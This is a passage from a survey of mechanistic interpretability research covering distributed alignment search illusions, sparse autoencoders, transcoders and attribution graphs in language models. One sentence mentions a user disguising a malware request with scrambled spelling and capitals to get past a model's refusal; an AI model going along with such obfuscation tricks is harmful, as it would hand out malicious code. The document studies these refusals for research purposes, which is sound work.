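A direction can change the right answer without carrying the feature at all. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network that copies its input x through three hidden units:

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

output = 2h₂ + h₃

Makelov and colleagues call h₁ causally disconnected because the output ignores it. They call h₂ dormant because it affects the output but stays the same for every input. Only h₃ carries the signal from input to output. The table shows the results of running the network on x = 1 with values patched in from a run on x = 5.

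| Patch | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| h₁ | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| h₂ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| h₁ and h₂ together | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| h₃ | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The patch in the last row looks like a complete success, although it leaves h₃ unchanged. The value along the diagonal direction differs between the two runs only because h₁ differs. Patching adds that difference along the whole direction, so half of it goes to h₂, which changes the output to 5. The same patch works for every pair of inputs, so interchange intervention accuracy would be 100%. The patch also takes the network off-distribution, since h₂ is never 2 on an ordinary input.

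Makelov and colleagues looked for the same pattern in GPT-2 small. They trained two DAS directions for the position of the repeated name, one in the MLP of layer 8 and one in the residual stream after that layer. Both locations are between the S-inhibition heads, which send the position signal, and the name movers, which use it. The MLP has 3,072 neurons but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in which its neurons can vary have no effect on its output.

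The table shows how much of the logit difference between the two names each patch removed, on names and sentence templates not used in training. A value above 100% means that the model on average prefers the wrong name. For the residual stream, "read" means read by the queries of the three name movers.

| Patch | MLP, layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole state | −8% | 123.6% |
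| Trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part that later computation reads | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Only the part that it ignores | 0% | 13.9% |

In the MLP, patching the trained direction removes nearly half of the logit difference, while patching the whole layer slightly increases it. Most of the direction's effect also disappears when its inactive part, which doesn't affect the output, is removed. Makelov and colleagues found a direction with an even larger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, which makes it doubtful that the search found something the layer had learned. The residual stream direction, however, keeps most of its effect without its inactive part. It is also close to the direction that most strongly shifts the name movers' attention between the names (cosine similarity 0.78), which is independent evidence for it.

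The illusion could explain why ROME can rewrite a fact in layers where causal tracing finds little sign of it, as Hase and colleagues had found. Makelov and colleagues showed that a ROME edit is often approximately equivalent to an intervention along one direction in the MLP. When they removed the part of that direction that has no effect on the MLP's output, the edits almost completely failed. An edit may therefore succeed by activating a dormant pathway, whether or not the layer stored the fact.

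### The reply

Geiger and other developers of DAS rejected the word "illusion". In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) regard these effects as facts about distributed representations and argue that the test for an illusion would also reject good directions. Their example is h₃, the one unit that carries the signal in the toy network. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), is the sum of a part that affects the output, (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a part that does not, (0, −0.4, 0.8). Patching along the full direction raises the output from 1 to 5, but patching along the first part alone raises it only to 1.8. Because this is just 20% of the full effect, the test would count h₃ as illusory.

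The calculation depends on leaving the readable part at its reduced length of about 0.45, whereas Makelov and colleagues patch along it at unit length. Wu and colleagues expect this to make the apparent illusion larger, but the output becomes 5, and both h₃ and the diagonal direction pass. The toy network reads its hidden state along a single direction, so every candidate has the same readable part once the lengths match, and the test cannot distinguish a good direction from a bad one. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation, which is that after a suitable rotation of the hidden units, the illusory direction takes the place of the faithful one. The GPT-2 results are therefore better evidence than the toy network.

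Wu and colleagues also question those results. Patching the MLP direction flipped the model's answer on only 4.2% of pairs, which they interpret as a failure to find any structure. They point out that the logit measure can exaggerate an effect, since lowering the right name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 counts as an effect of about 50% without changing any answer. Makelov and colleagues prefer the logit measure because several components often contribute to one signal, and three components with an effect of this size would together reverse the answer. The logit measure seems more informative than the share of flipped answers when the question is how much one component contributes.

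The criticism of the factual recall experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. A direction can pass such a test by making the model repeat the source's answer, which does not show how the model recalls facts in general. The conference version of the paper (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024), which Geiger co-authored, suggests that the illusion is strongest when the search overfits a small dataset.

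When Wu and colleagues repeated the IOI experiment, they got an accuracy of 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP, close to the original results. So both groups accept that the residual stream after layer 8 carries the position of the name and that the MLP carries little of it. They disagree about what to call an effect that exists only under intervention. Such an effect can be a real property of the network's weights and still be irrelevant to how the network processes ordinary text.

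### Maps that can fit any algorithm

DAS can only rotate the coordinates of a hidden state. The definition of causal abstraction has no such restriction, and some features may not lie along straight directions. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be mapped perfectly onto any algorithm if the map can be any invertible function.

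One assumption is that different inputs produce different hidden states. A sufficiently complex map can then work out the input from the state, calculate any variable the algorithm needs, and give that variable its own coordinates. Another assumption is that the hidden states can produce every possible output, so some state always gives the answer the algorithm requires and, roughly speaking, the map can carry out the algorithm itself.

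Sutter and colleagues confirmed this on language models with random weights. Their nonlinear maps reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on indirect object identification, both in these models and in the smallest trained Pythia models, though none of them can do the task. As training progressed, simpler maps were enough for a perfect score, so the complexity of the map may contain information that the score does not. But nobody has a principled rule for how much complexity to allow. A high score is evidence about the network only if we also assume something about how the network encodes information.

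### When a part has more effect than the whole

The problem remains even when the search is restricted to linear directions. On CausalGym, a benchmark of 29 linguistic tasks, the median score of DAS is two to three times that of whole-state patching. This is odd because the whole state contains the part that DAS patches. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, worked out when this happens and how much of the difference comes from training.

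The output measure z is the logit of the source's answer minus the logit of the base's answer. The total effect T is the change in z when the source prompt replaces the base prompt. G is the change in z from patching the whole state at one place, and e is the change from patching a trained direction there. Whole-state patching involves no training, so it can transfer only what the network itself computed at that place. This makes G a natural reference for e.

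G equals T exactly at the readout, which is the residual stream at the last token after the last layer, because everything that affects the answer has to pass through that state. G also equals T when the researcher patches every position of a layer at once, if the two prompts have the same length and their tokens line up. When the researcher patches a single position in an earlier layer, other positions carry part of the information, so the researcher has to measure G.

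Let w be the gradient of z with respect to the state, which gives the direction in which z rises fastest. To first order, the approximation that attribution patching also uses, a change v in the state changes z by w · v. Patching the whole state therefore has the effect w · Δ. Patching along d moves the state by (d · Δ)d, so

e(d) ≈ (w · d)(d · Δ)

If a researcher splits Δ into orthogonal parts, the parts add up to Δ and their effects add up to w · Δ. One part's effect can exceed this total only if the combined effect of the other parts is negative.

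Tanyel and Ayvaz collect the effects of all directions in one matrix:

M = average over pairs of ½(wΔᵀ + Δwᵀ)

The average effect of d is then dᵀMd. The trace of M, the sum of its diagonal entries, is the effect of whole-state patching. The largest eigenvalue of M is the largest effect any single direction can have. Both can be computed before training a direction.

In their two-dimensional example, the feature changes the state by Δ = (1, 0) and the gradient is w = (1, 1). This gives

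M = [1, ½; ½, 0]

with trace 1 and eigenvalues 1.207 and −0.207. The table also includes a second case, in which the gradient is w = (0, 1).

| Gradient | Patch | Change in the state | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | Whole state | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 1) | Best direction | (0.854, 0.354) | 1.207 |
| (1, 1) | Remainder | (0.146, −0.354) | −0.207 |
| (0, 1) | Whole state | (1, 0) | 0 |
| (0, 1) | Best direction | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 |
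| (0, 1) | Remainder | (0.5, −0.5) | −0.5 |

The feature's own direction is (1, 0), and with the first gradient it has an effect of exactly 1. The best direction lies halfway between the feature and the gradient. Its effect is larger because it moves the state by 0.354 along the second coordinate, which the input did not change, so ranking directions by effect size would put this less accurate direction first. The remainder undoes the movement along the second coordinate, so its negative effect is not a separate mechanism in the network.

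In the second case the output does not depend on the feature, so whole-state patching correctly has no effect. A trained direction could still have an effect of 0.5. This is the illusion that Makelov and colleagues described, where the first coordinate is disconnected and the second is dormant.

### Changing only the training objective

Cross-entropy keeps falling as the patched model assigns its answer a higher probability, so training keeps rewarding a larger effect even after the output has reached the value that the source prompt would produce. To test whether this explains the excess, Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS directions with different objectives from the same random starting points. They used 90 tasks and 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters, and kept the 1,168 combinations with enough data and a clearly positive total effect.

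At the readout, directions trained with cross-entropy had an effect above T in 1,103 of these cases, with a median between 1.64 and 3.00 times T depending on the model. Directions trained with a squared error that penalises any departure from T had effects a median of 3.0% away from it. Directions trained to match the source run's whole distribution over next tokens had median effects of 0.91 to 1.06 times T. The network, prompts and starting directions were the same for all three objectives, so the choice of objective must account for most of the excess.

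The geometry predicts how large the excess can be. If all pairs share one gradient direction, and θ is its angle to the average change in the state, then

largest effect / whole-state effect = ½(1 + 1/cos θ)

The median angle on tasks with two possible answers was 79.7°. At that angle, intervening on a single direction can have up to about 3.3 times the effect of intervening on the whole state. In the 13 models that don't cap their logits, this formula predicted the largest effect with a median error of 2.1% to 5.6%.

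A more favourable possible explanation for the excess is that the two prompts differ in a second feature that pushes the answer the other way, and DAS may have separated the two features. In CausalGym's agreement tasks, for example, the subject can change from "minister" to "senators", which alters both the noun and its number. Tanyel and Ayvaz rebuilt six of these tasks so that only the number changed. DAS still exceeded T in all 84 combinations of task and model, by about as much as before.

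Inside the network, they compared DAS with whole-state patching in the six smallest models, at 18,221 places (each a region of the sentence at one layer). DAS trained with cross-entropy had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 places. At 4,300 places, it changed the output even though whole-state patching had no significant positive effect. These changes were mostly small, with a median of 0.04 T.

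Inside the network, directions trained with squared error toward T also had a larger effect than whole-state patching, by a median of 0.09 T, because a single place normally produces only part of the total effect. With G as the target, the same loss gave an effect close to G. An untrained direction can also exceed whole-state patching. Outside the indirect-object tasks, patching along the average difference between the two classes of prompt gave 0.88 times the summed effect of whole-state patching, and patching along the average gradient gave 0.93 times, but the direction halfway between them gave 2.11 times.

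Much of the excess arises because the patch increases later layers' attention to the patched position. In one movie review, patching the whole state at the verb "cherished" in layer 10 of Qwen2.5-0.5B changed the answer by 0.09 T, while patching only the DAS direction changed it by 0.86 T. The effect of the DAS patch fell to 0.09 T when all later attention weights were held at their original values. Across all places, holding these weights fixed removed 58% of the summed excess but only 10% of the summed effect of whole-state patching.

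### A three-step check

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting a learned effect as follows:

1. Measure G\*, the effect of whole-state patching in its best context, with a confidence interval. To find that context, the researcher patches the place by itself and then jointly with each other region in its layer, and uses the training pairs to choose the setting in which the place adds most. G\* is what it adds in that setting on the test pairs. At the readout, G\* is simply T.
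2. Report the ratio e/G\*. If its interval lies above 1, attribute the excess to the direction that the objective chose, and do not count it as stronger evidence about the place.
3. If e is clearly above zero but G\* is not, do not treat e as evidence that the network uses the place.

In every case, they also measure e with attention held fixed. The whole check takes at most five patched runs per pair and works for directions from any method. Three places in the movie review give three different results:

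| Place | e (in units of T) | G\* (in units of T) | e/G\* | Share of e removed by holding attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 17% |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 8.5 | 89% |
| "I", layer 16 | 0.048 | about 0 | – | 88% |

The check doesn't overturn every published result. An earlier study reported that a sentiment direction in Pythia-1.4B recovered 109.8% of the logit difference, where whole-state patching gives exactly 100%. Tanyel and Ayvaz repeated the experiment and got 114.7%, but with an interval from 85.0% to 137.4%, so the direction may not recover more than the whole state does. On CausalGym, by contrast, almost all of DAS's lead over whole-state patching was excess. Benchmarks that count correct answers, such as RAVEL and most of MIB, can miss an excess entirely, because the two patches score the same once both give the right answer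 on every pair.

### Reading an effect above the whole-state reference

If patching a direction has a reliably larger effect than patching the whole state at the same place, the intervention has done something that copying the network's own change there would not do. This conclusion rests on the two measured effects and doesn't need the first-order theory. It is strongest at the readout, where patching the whole state reproduces the source run's answer exactly.

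A direction may still carry the feature even if patching it has a larger effect than patching the whole state. The residual stream direction that Makelov and colleagues validated removed 140.7% of the logit difference, compared with 123.6% for the whole state. Such an excess can arise when the direction leaves out a second feature that has the opposite effect. Suppose two features change the state by Δ = (1, 1) and the gradient is w = (1, −0.5). Patching the whole state has an effect of 0.5, while patching a direction that carries only the first feature has an effect of 1. The rebuilt agreement tasks make this an unlikely explanation for most of the excess that Tanyel and Ayvaz measured, although Tanyel and Ayvaz concede that those tasks cannot separate number from other properties of the plural form.

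A direction may not carry the feature even if patching it has no larger effect than patching the whole state. In the toy network of Makelov and colleagues, patching the illusory direction and patching the whole state both raise the output by exactly 4, so the three-step check would not detect the problem. Whole-state patching also copies every feature in which the two prompts differ. Patching the whole state of "Tokyo" into a prompt about Paris can change the language and the time zone along with the continent, and the size of the effect on the continent does not show whether the others changed. To find out whether a direction is specific to the continent, a researcher still has to ask the patched model which language people speak in Paris.

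## Graphs of features, from 2024

Distributed alignment search starts from a feature that the researcher has already named. To explain a behaviour without such a hypothesis, researchers need a graph whose nodes people can interpret individually, and heads and neurons are seldom interpretable in this way. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, and heads and whole MLP blocks serve even more purposes. If a neuron responds to legal terms, rhymes and the colour red, an edge leading out of it doesn't show which of these matters to the next component, and ablating the neuron removes all three. A likely cause of polysemanticity is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has neurons, so the features have to share them.

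Since 2024, researchers have built graphs whose nodes are learned features. These nodes are easier to interpret, but they come from a second network that only approximates the original, so researchers also have to check that the two networks compute their outputs in the same way.

### Sparse autoencoders and feature circuits

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites an activation vector x as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

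x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

Each direction vᵢ is a candidate feature, fᵢ is its activation, b is a constant and ε is the part the SAE does not reproduce. Training minimises the error plus a penalty on the activations, and this penalty keeps most of them at zero on any given token.

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of Pythia-70M. An SAE's reconstruction plus its error term ε equals the original activation exactly, so they could treat every feature and every error term as a component of the model. They estimated each component's indirect effect with integrated gradients, kept the components whose effect exceeded a threshold, and selected edges in a similar way.

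Marks and colleagues tested the method on subject–verb agreement, with sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", which should continue with "does" rather than "do". Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. This comparison favours the features, because an error term is a whole vector but counts as one node. When they removed the residual stream's error terms, the circuits performed far worse.

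They also interpreted one circuit of 86 nodes in detail. Some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural and promote matching verbs. Others detect the boundary of the clause between the subject and the verb, and help carry the subject's number to the end of that clause. This circuit's faithfulness was 0.21, so it accounts for about a fifth of the model's performance on the task.

### Removing features irrelevant to a task

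Marks and colleagues also used a feature circuit to correct a classifier, with a technique they call SHIFT. They trained the classifier to tell professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it could succeed by detecting gender alone. Its circuit contained 67 features. They looked at the texts that activated each one, judged 55 irrelevant to profession, and set those to zero.

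The table gives results on a balanced set that also included female professors and male nurses. The gender column shows how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender (ideally 50%). "Worst group" is the lowest accuracy for any combination of gender and profession.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
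| 55 features removed, then retrained on the biased data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons removed, chosen with the balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on the balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Removing neurons worked less well, even though Marks and colleagues had used the balanced data to identify which ones carried gender. This is good evidence that the features separate gender from profession better than neurons do in this model. It is weaker evidence that SHIFT would find an unknown bias, because they had built the dataset around gender and knew what to look for.

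### Transcoders

An SAE describes a state of the network but not how an MLP turns one state into the next. An SAE feature before the MLP may affect a feature after it through thousands of neurons, and the strength of the connection changes with the input. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, addressed this with transcoders, which are trained to predict an MLP's output from its input using a few active features at a time.

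Each transcoder feature has an encoder vector e, which determines what activates it, and a decoder vector d, which it adds to the output. If feature i has activation zᵢ, its direct contribution to a later feature j at the same token is

zᵢ · (dᵢ · eⱼ)

Only zᵢ depends on the prompt. The product dᵢ · eⱼ is fixed after training, so it describes the connection on every input. Suppose patching on one prompt shows that a feature for Polish surnames activates a later feature. That experiment doesn't show whether English surnames would also activate it, but a researcher can use the fixed products to compare all earlier features at once.

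To test whether such connections are informative, Dunefsky and colleagues tried to work out what a feature in GPT-2 small detects without reading any text that activates it. The feature received input from other features that detect semicolons, surnames, years and an opening bracket. They guessed that it detects semicolons in academic citations, and the texts that activated it most strongly confirmed this.

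They also examined how GPT-2 small completes a range of years with a later one, a task that Conmy and colleagues had used to test ACDC. When they kept only a few components of MLP 10, transcoder features preserved the behaviour better than the same number of neurons. But adding the 24th feature sharply reduced performance, apparently because that feature promotes all two-digit endings equally. The full transcoder also performed worse than the original model.

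### From transcoder to attribution graph

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed this approach at Anthropic into a method for drawing a graph of the model's computation on a single prompt. They replaced separate transcoders with a cross-layer transcoder, or CLT. A CLT feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

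predicted MLP output at layer ℓ = Σ W(k→ℓ) a(k), summed over layers k ≤ ℓ

Here a(k) contains the activations of the features that read at layer k, and W(k→ℓ) contains their decoder vectors for layer ℓ.

This makes graphs shorter. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The CLT merged these into features at layer 1. The average path from prompt to output fell from 3.7 steps to 2.3. However, the longer graph also contained Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforced each other, which the CLT graph does not show. If the model itself works that way, the shorter graph is less accurate.

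Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, with up to 30 million features. When the largest CLT for the research model took over from its MLPs, the most likely next token stayed the same on only about half of the test prompts. To study a particular prompt, they therefore build a local replacement model:

1. Replace the MLPs with the CLT.
2. Add the CLT's reconstruction error on this prompt to each layer as a constant, called an error node.
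3. Hold the attention weights and the normalisation factors at their values from the original run.

By construction, the result reproduces every activation and output of the original model on that prompt, so the match is not evidence that the two share a mechanism.

With attention and normalisation fixed, features affect one another linearly. The nodes of the attribution graph are the active features, the token embeddings, the error nodes and the most likely output tokens. The edge from a source feature s to a target t has the weight

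edge(s→t) = aₛ · w(s→t)

where aₛ is the source's activation and w(s→t) adds up every route from its decoder vectors to the target's encoder vector, through the residual stream or attention heads but not through other features. An edge is therefore a direct effect, and a chain of edges describes an indirect one. The edges into a feature add up to the input that determines whether it activates.

The research model continues "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In its graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" lead to features that promote each initial in its position, and these lead to a feature for saying "DAG". Negating the features for "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the intermediate feature for "DA", as expected from the graph.

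### Pruning and the influence matrix

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune each graph by measuring how much every node influences the output along all routes. They take the absolute value of every edge and scale the edges into each node to sum to 1. The scaled edges form a matrix A, with a row for each target and a column for each source. A² contains the strengths of all two-step routes, A³ those of all three-step routes, and so on. The total influence is

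B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. Consider a graph in which node 3 takes 0.25 of its input from node 1 and 0.75 from node 2. Node 2 takes 0.6 from node 1 and 0.4 from an error node.

| Route | Direct (A) | Two steps (A²) | Influence (B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Node 1 to node 3 | 0.25 | 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45 | 0.70 |
| Error node to node 3 | 0 | 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.30 | 0.30 |
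| Node 2 to node 3 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |

The error node has no direct edge to node 3 but accounts for 30% of its input. If node 1 is a word in the prompt and node 3 is the output, the graph traces 70% of the output back to the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues call this share the replacement score. On one of the prompts they used to develop the method, the score was 0.61 with a CLT and 0.37 with separate transcoders with the same total number of features.

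By default, pruning keeps the nodes responsible for 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges responsible for 98% of the influence that remains. This leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges.

Influence doesn't distinguish promotion from suppression, because it uses absolute values. If node 1 suppressed node 3 directly but promoted it through node 2, the net effect would be proportional to 0.45 − 0.25 = 0.20, but node 1's influence would still be 0.70. The score is suitable for deciding what to keep in the graph, but predicting an intervention's effect also requires the signs.

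### Testing the graph in the original model

The graph describes the local replacement model, so Ameisen and colleagues test its predictions by changing features in the original. Since a CLT feature writes to several layers, adding its decoder vector at each one during a run could count its effect twice: the change at layer 3 may already follow from the change at layer 2. They avoid this with constrained patching:

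1. Choose a range of layers and calculate what their MLP outputs would be if the feature had a different activation and nothing else changed.
2. Run the model with those MLP outputs fixed at the calculated values and attention held at its original weights.
3. Let the MLPs after the range recompute, and measure the later features and the output.

A direct edge will almost always pass this test, because the graph and the experiment use the same decoder vectors, encoder vectors and fixed attention. Ameisen and colleagues therefore look for evidence in the indirect effects. If the graph shows that feature A activates B and B activates C, suppressing A will lower B almost regardless of whether the graph is right, but a fall in C is evidence for the graph.

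In Claude 3.5 Haiku's graph for 36 + 59, one route handles the final digits and another handles the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the features for the final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98. Only the final digit changed, which supports the claim that the routes are separate. These results do not establish how the model combines digits. An answer of 98 would fit the model adding 9 to 9, but suppressing the final 9 gave 91 instead of the 92 expected from adding 6 to 6.

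In a broader test, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts and measured the change in every later feature. The Spearman correlation between a feature's influence in the graph and the measured effect was 0.72. This correlation compares ranks and ignores the direction of the effect, so it shows that the graph is fairly good at identifying which features affect one another.

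Another test was to make the same change in the local replacement model and the original model, then compare the effects on later layers. One layer later, the cosine similarity between the effects was about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The disagreement grew from layer to layer, especially in the size of the effects. A mechanism that spans a few layers therefore has better support than a long path through the whole model. Attention was held fixed in both models, so the 0.8 doesn't include errors from ignoring changes in attention.

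*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) reports closer agreement for graphs of whole conversations. Across 36,000 interventions, the sign of an edge matched the sign of the measured effect at least 95% of the time in every graph. The test covered only the 40 strongest edges between layers in each graph, which are presumably the easiest to get right.

A transcoder can also match an MLP's outputs by a different method, such as memorising common cases. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes a proposed remedy, Jacobian matching, which also penalises differences between the transcoder's derivatives and the MLP's. This would make the two respond more similarly to small changes in their input, which ordinary training does not require.

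### Why attention goes where it does

The most serious omission results from fixing the attention weights. An attribution graph shows what information a head moves between tokens, but not why the head attends to one token and not another. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". The graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the prediction "Sally", but it omits the interesting step, where an induction head attends to "Sally" because the word before it was also "Aunt".

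When Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph likewise traces the answer "B" back to the letter B in the list of options, but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. A graph with fixed attention would also omit an essential step of the indirect object circuit, in which S-inhibition heads change the queries of the name movers.

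Two 2026 papers try to explain attention weights. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) divides each attention score into contributions from pairs of components of the query and key weights. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traces the signals behind each attention decision in the original model instead of a replacement. Explaining attention in terms of features takes a lot of computation because each score depends on pairs of features, so the number of possible explanations grows with the square of the number of features.

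Error nodes leave another gap in the graphs because they have no incoming edges. When a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitals, almost all the nodes on those words were error nodes, and Ameisen and colleagues could not trace why the model refused.

The graph also leaves out inactive features, although their inactivity may explain the output. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer, and the names of familiar people suppress them. To explain why the model invents a fact, a researcher has to know why these features stayed off. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin", so the method again needed a second prompt.

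The features may be narrower than the concepts a researcher has in mind. In a set of twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", no feature was active on every prompt. Ameisen and colleagues group related features by hand into "supernodes", which makes the graph readable but adds a subjective step.

### Interference weights and coactivation

An attribution graph covers one prompt. For a description that holds across prompts, a researcher can use the fixed part of each connection, which for a CLT is

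Vₛₜ = (sum of s's decoder vectors for the layers between s and t) · (t's encoder vector)

The difficulty is interference, which arises because millions of features share a residual stream with far fewer dimensions. Their vectors inevitably overlap, so nearly every pair has some connection. Many of these connections have no effect because the two features are never active together. In the 18-layer model, a significant share of even the largest positive weights connected features that were never active together in a sample of about 150 million tokens.

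Ameisen and colleagues correct for interference with the target-weighted expected residual attribution, or TWERA:

TWERA = Vₛₜ · E[aₛaₜ] / E[aₜ]

Here E is the average over a large sample of text. Suppose a source has a weight of 4 to one target, but the two are never active at the same time. Its TWERA for that target is 0. If the source has a weight of 0.5 to a second target, and its activation is 3 whenever that target is active, the TWERA is 1.5 and the second target moves to the top of the list.

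For a feature that promotes the names of games, ranking connections by TWERA removed many unrelated targets and kept sensible ones, such as a feature for ultimate frisbee. But some connections with tiny weights also ranked near the top because their features are so often active together, so the ranking partly measures correlation. TWERA also misses strong suppression, because if one feature always prevents another from activating, the two are never active together and the score is zero.

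### Predicting which feature will change an answer

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2026) tested whether TWERA helps predict the effect of an intervention. When a model answers "What is the color of grass?", several CLT features for "green" are active. Two of them looked alike by the usual criteria, since similar texts activated them and both directly promoted words for green. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", but suppressing the other had no effect.

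Both features were about green, but they had different downstream connections and affected different kinds of answer. The feature that changed the answer led to features for naming colours, including one for saying "green". The other led to features for the codes that web pages use for colours. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green, suppressing this second feature changed the answer from 00FF00, the code for green, to 0000FF, the code for blue.

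To check whether this generalises, the researchers collected ten groups of three to five similar features. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features using different information about them. A normalised rank of 0 means the model always put the right feature first, and random guessing would average 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Normalised rank |
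|---|---|
| Texts that activate it | 0.457 |
| The same texts and the words it promotes | 0.446 |
| The same texts and its TWERA-ranked connections | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The usual descriptions were hardly better than guessing, so the texts that activate a feature may be a poor guide to its effect. Downstream connections helped, but even the best result was much closer to chance than to perfect prediction. With only ten groups, the size of the improvement is uncertain, and Anthropic asks readers to treat the work as preliminary.

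### Are learned features necessary?

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, dispute the claim that neurons make poor nodes. They point out that earlier comparisons used the coordinates of the MLP's output, where a final matrix has already mixed the neurons. In Llama 3.1 8B, using the neurons' own activations gave circuits about 100 times smaller. With a more accurate gradient method, about 200 neurons reached nearly perfect faithfulness on the agreement tasks that Marks and colleagues used. The earlier figure of 1,500 neurons therefore probably exaggerated the advantage of learned features.

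Arora and colleagues also searched the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B for a circuit that Anthropic had found in Claude 3.5 Haiku with a CLT. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Haiku first identifies Texas and then Austin. In Llama, they found 257 important neurons and selected 23 with meaningful descriptions, which formed six groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activations of five of the six groups altered Llama's top answer. For instance, suppressing the "Texas" group made it name the capital of another state.

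Neurons are an attractive default because using them requires no extra training and leaves no reconstruction error. But Arora and colleagues chose the 23 neurons partly because their descriptions made sense, so the result doesn't show that the other 234 are equally readable. The researchers concede that a full circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### Other models and architectures

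Outside Anthropic, *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) released software for training CLTs and reported replacement scores of about 0.8 on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies attribution graphs to models that process both images and text, and *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) extends transcoder circuits to models of single-cell biology.

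*DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) adapted the method to FLUX.1, which generates images by removing noise in several steps. One experiment tested ways to overcome the model's tendency to give an object a particular colour. Changing features selected from the graph corrected the colour more often than changing the target feature alone, and destroyed the object less often than changing the same number of features selected by coactivation. Annotators judged the images without knowing which intervention had produced them. This is some evidence that a graph can help find interventions with fewer side effects.

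Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans rhymes. After "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," features for "rabbit" became active at the line break, before the model wrote the next line. When the researchers injected a feature for another word, the ending changed only if they did so at the line break. The planning result has been harder to reproduce in small models.

Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tested four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Injecting a rhyme feature worked only at or next to the end of the prompt, just before the model had to produce the rhyming word. When the model had to write a whole line, injecting the feature at the preceding line break put the new word first in the line in 703 of 720 samples from one model, but did not redirect the rhyme at the end.

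Jacopin had selected features by the words they promote instead of tracing them through a graph, so the experiment could have missed features that represent a plan. Patching the whole state avoids this problem because it doesn't require choosing features. Jacopin took two poems that differed only in the last word of the third line. At every layer of Gemma 2 2B, he copied the entire state at the line break from one poem to the other. The rhyme of the next line changed to match the other poem in 11 of 1,260 samples, compared with 4 without patching, a difference that chance could explain.

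This does not refute the result for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Jacopin estimates is at least a hundred times larger. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) used transcoder graphs on Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters and found stronger signs of planning in the larger ones. Small models may choose a rhyming word only when they reach it.

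## When the intervention alters the conditions it is meant to test, from 2024

To test a circuit, researchers replace the activity of everything outside it. The circuit then receives altered inputs, so its score depends on the replacement as well as on the circuit. Patching a single state can similarly put the network in a condition that no ordinary input produces, and the resulting behaviour may be poor evidence of how the network normally works.

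### Faithfulness scores depend on the ablation

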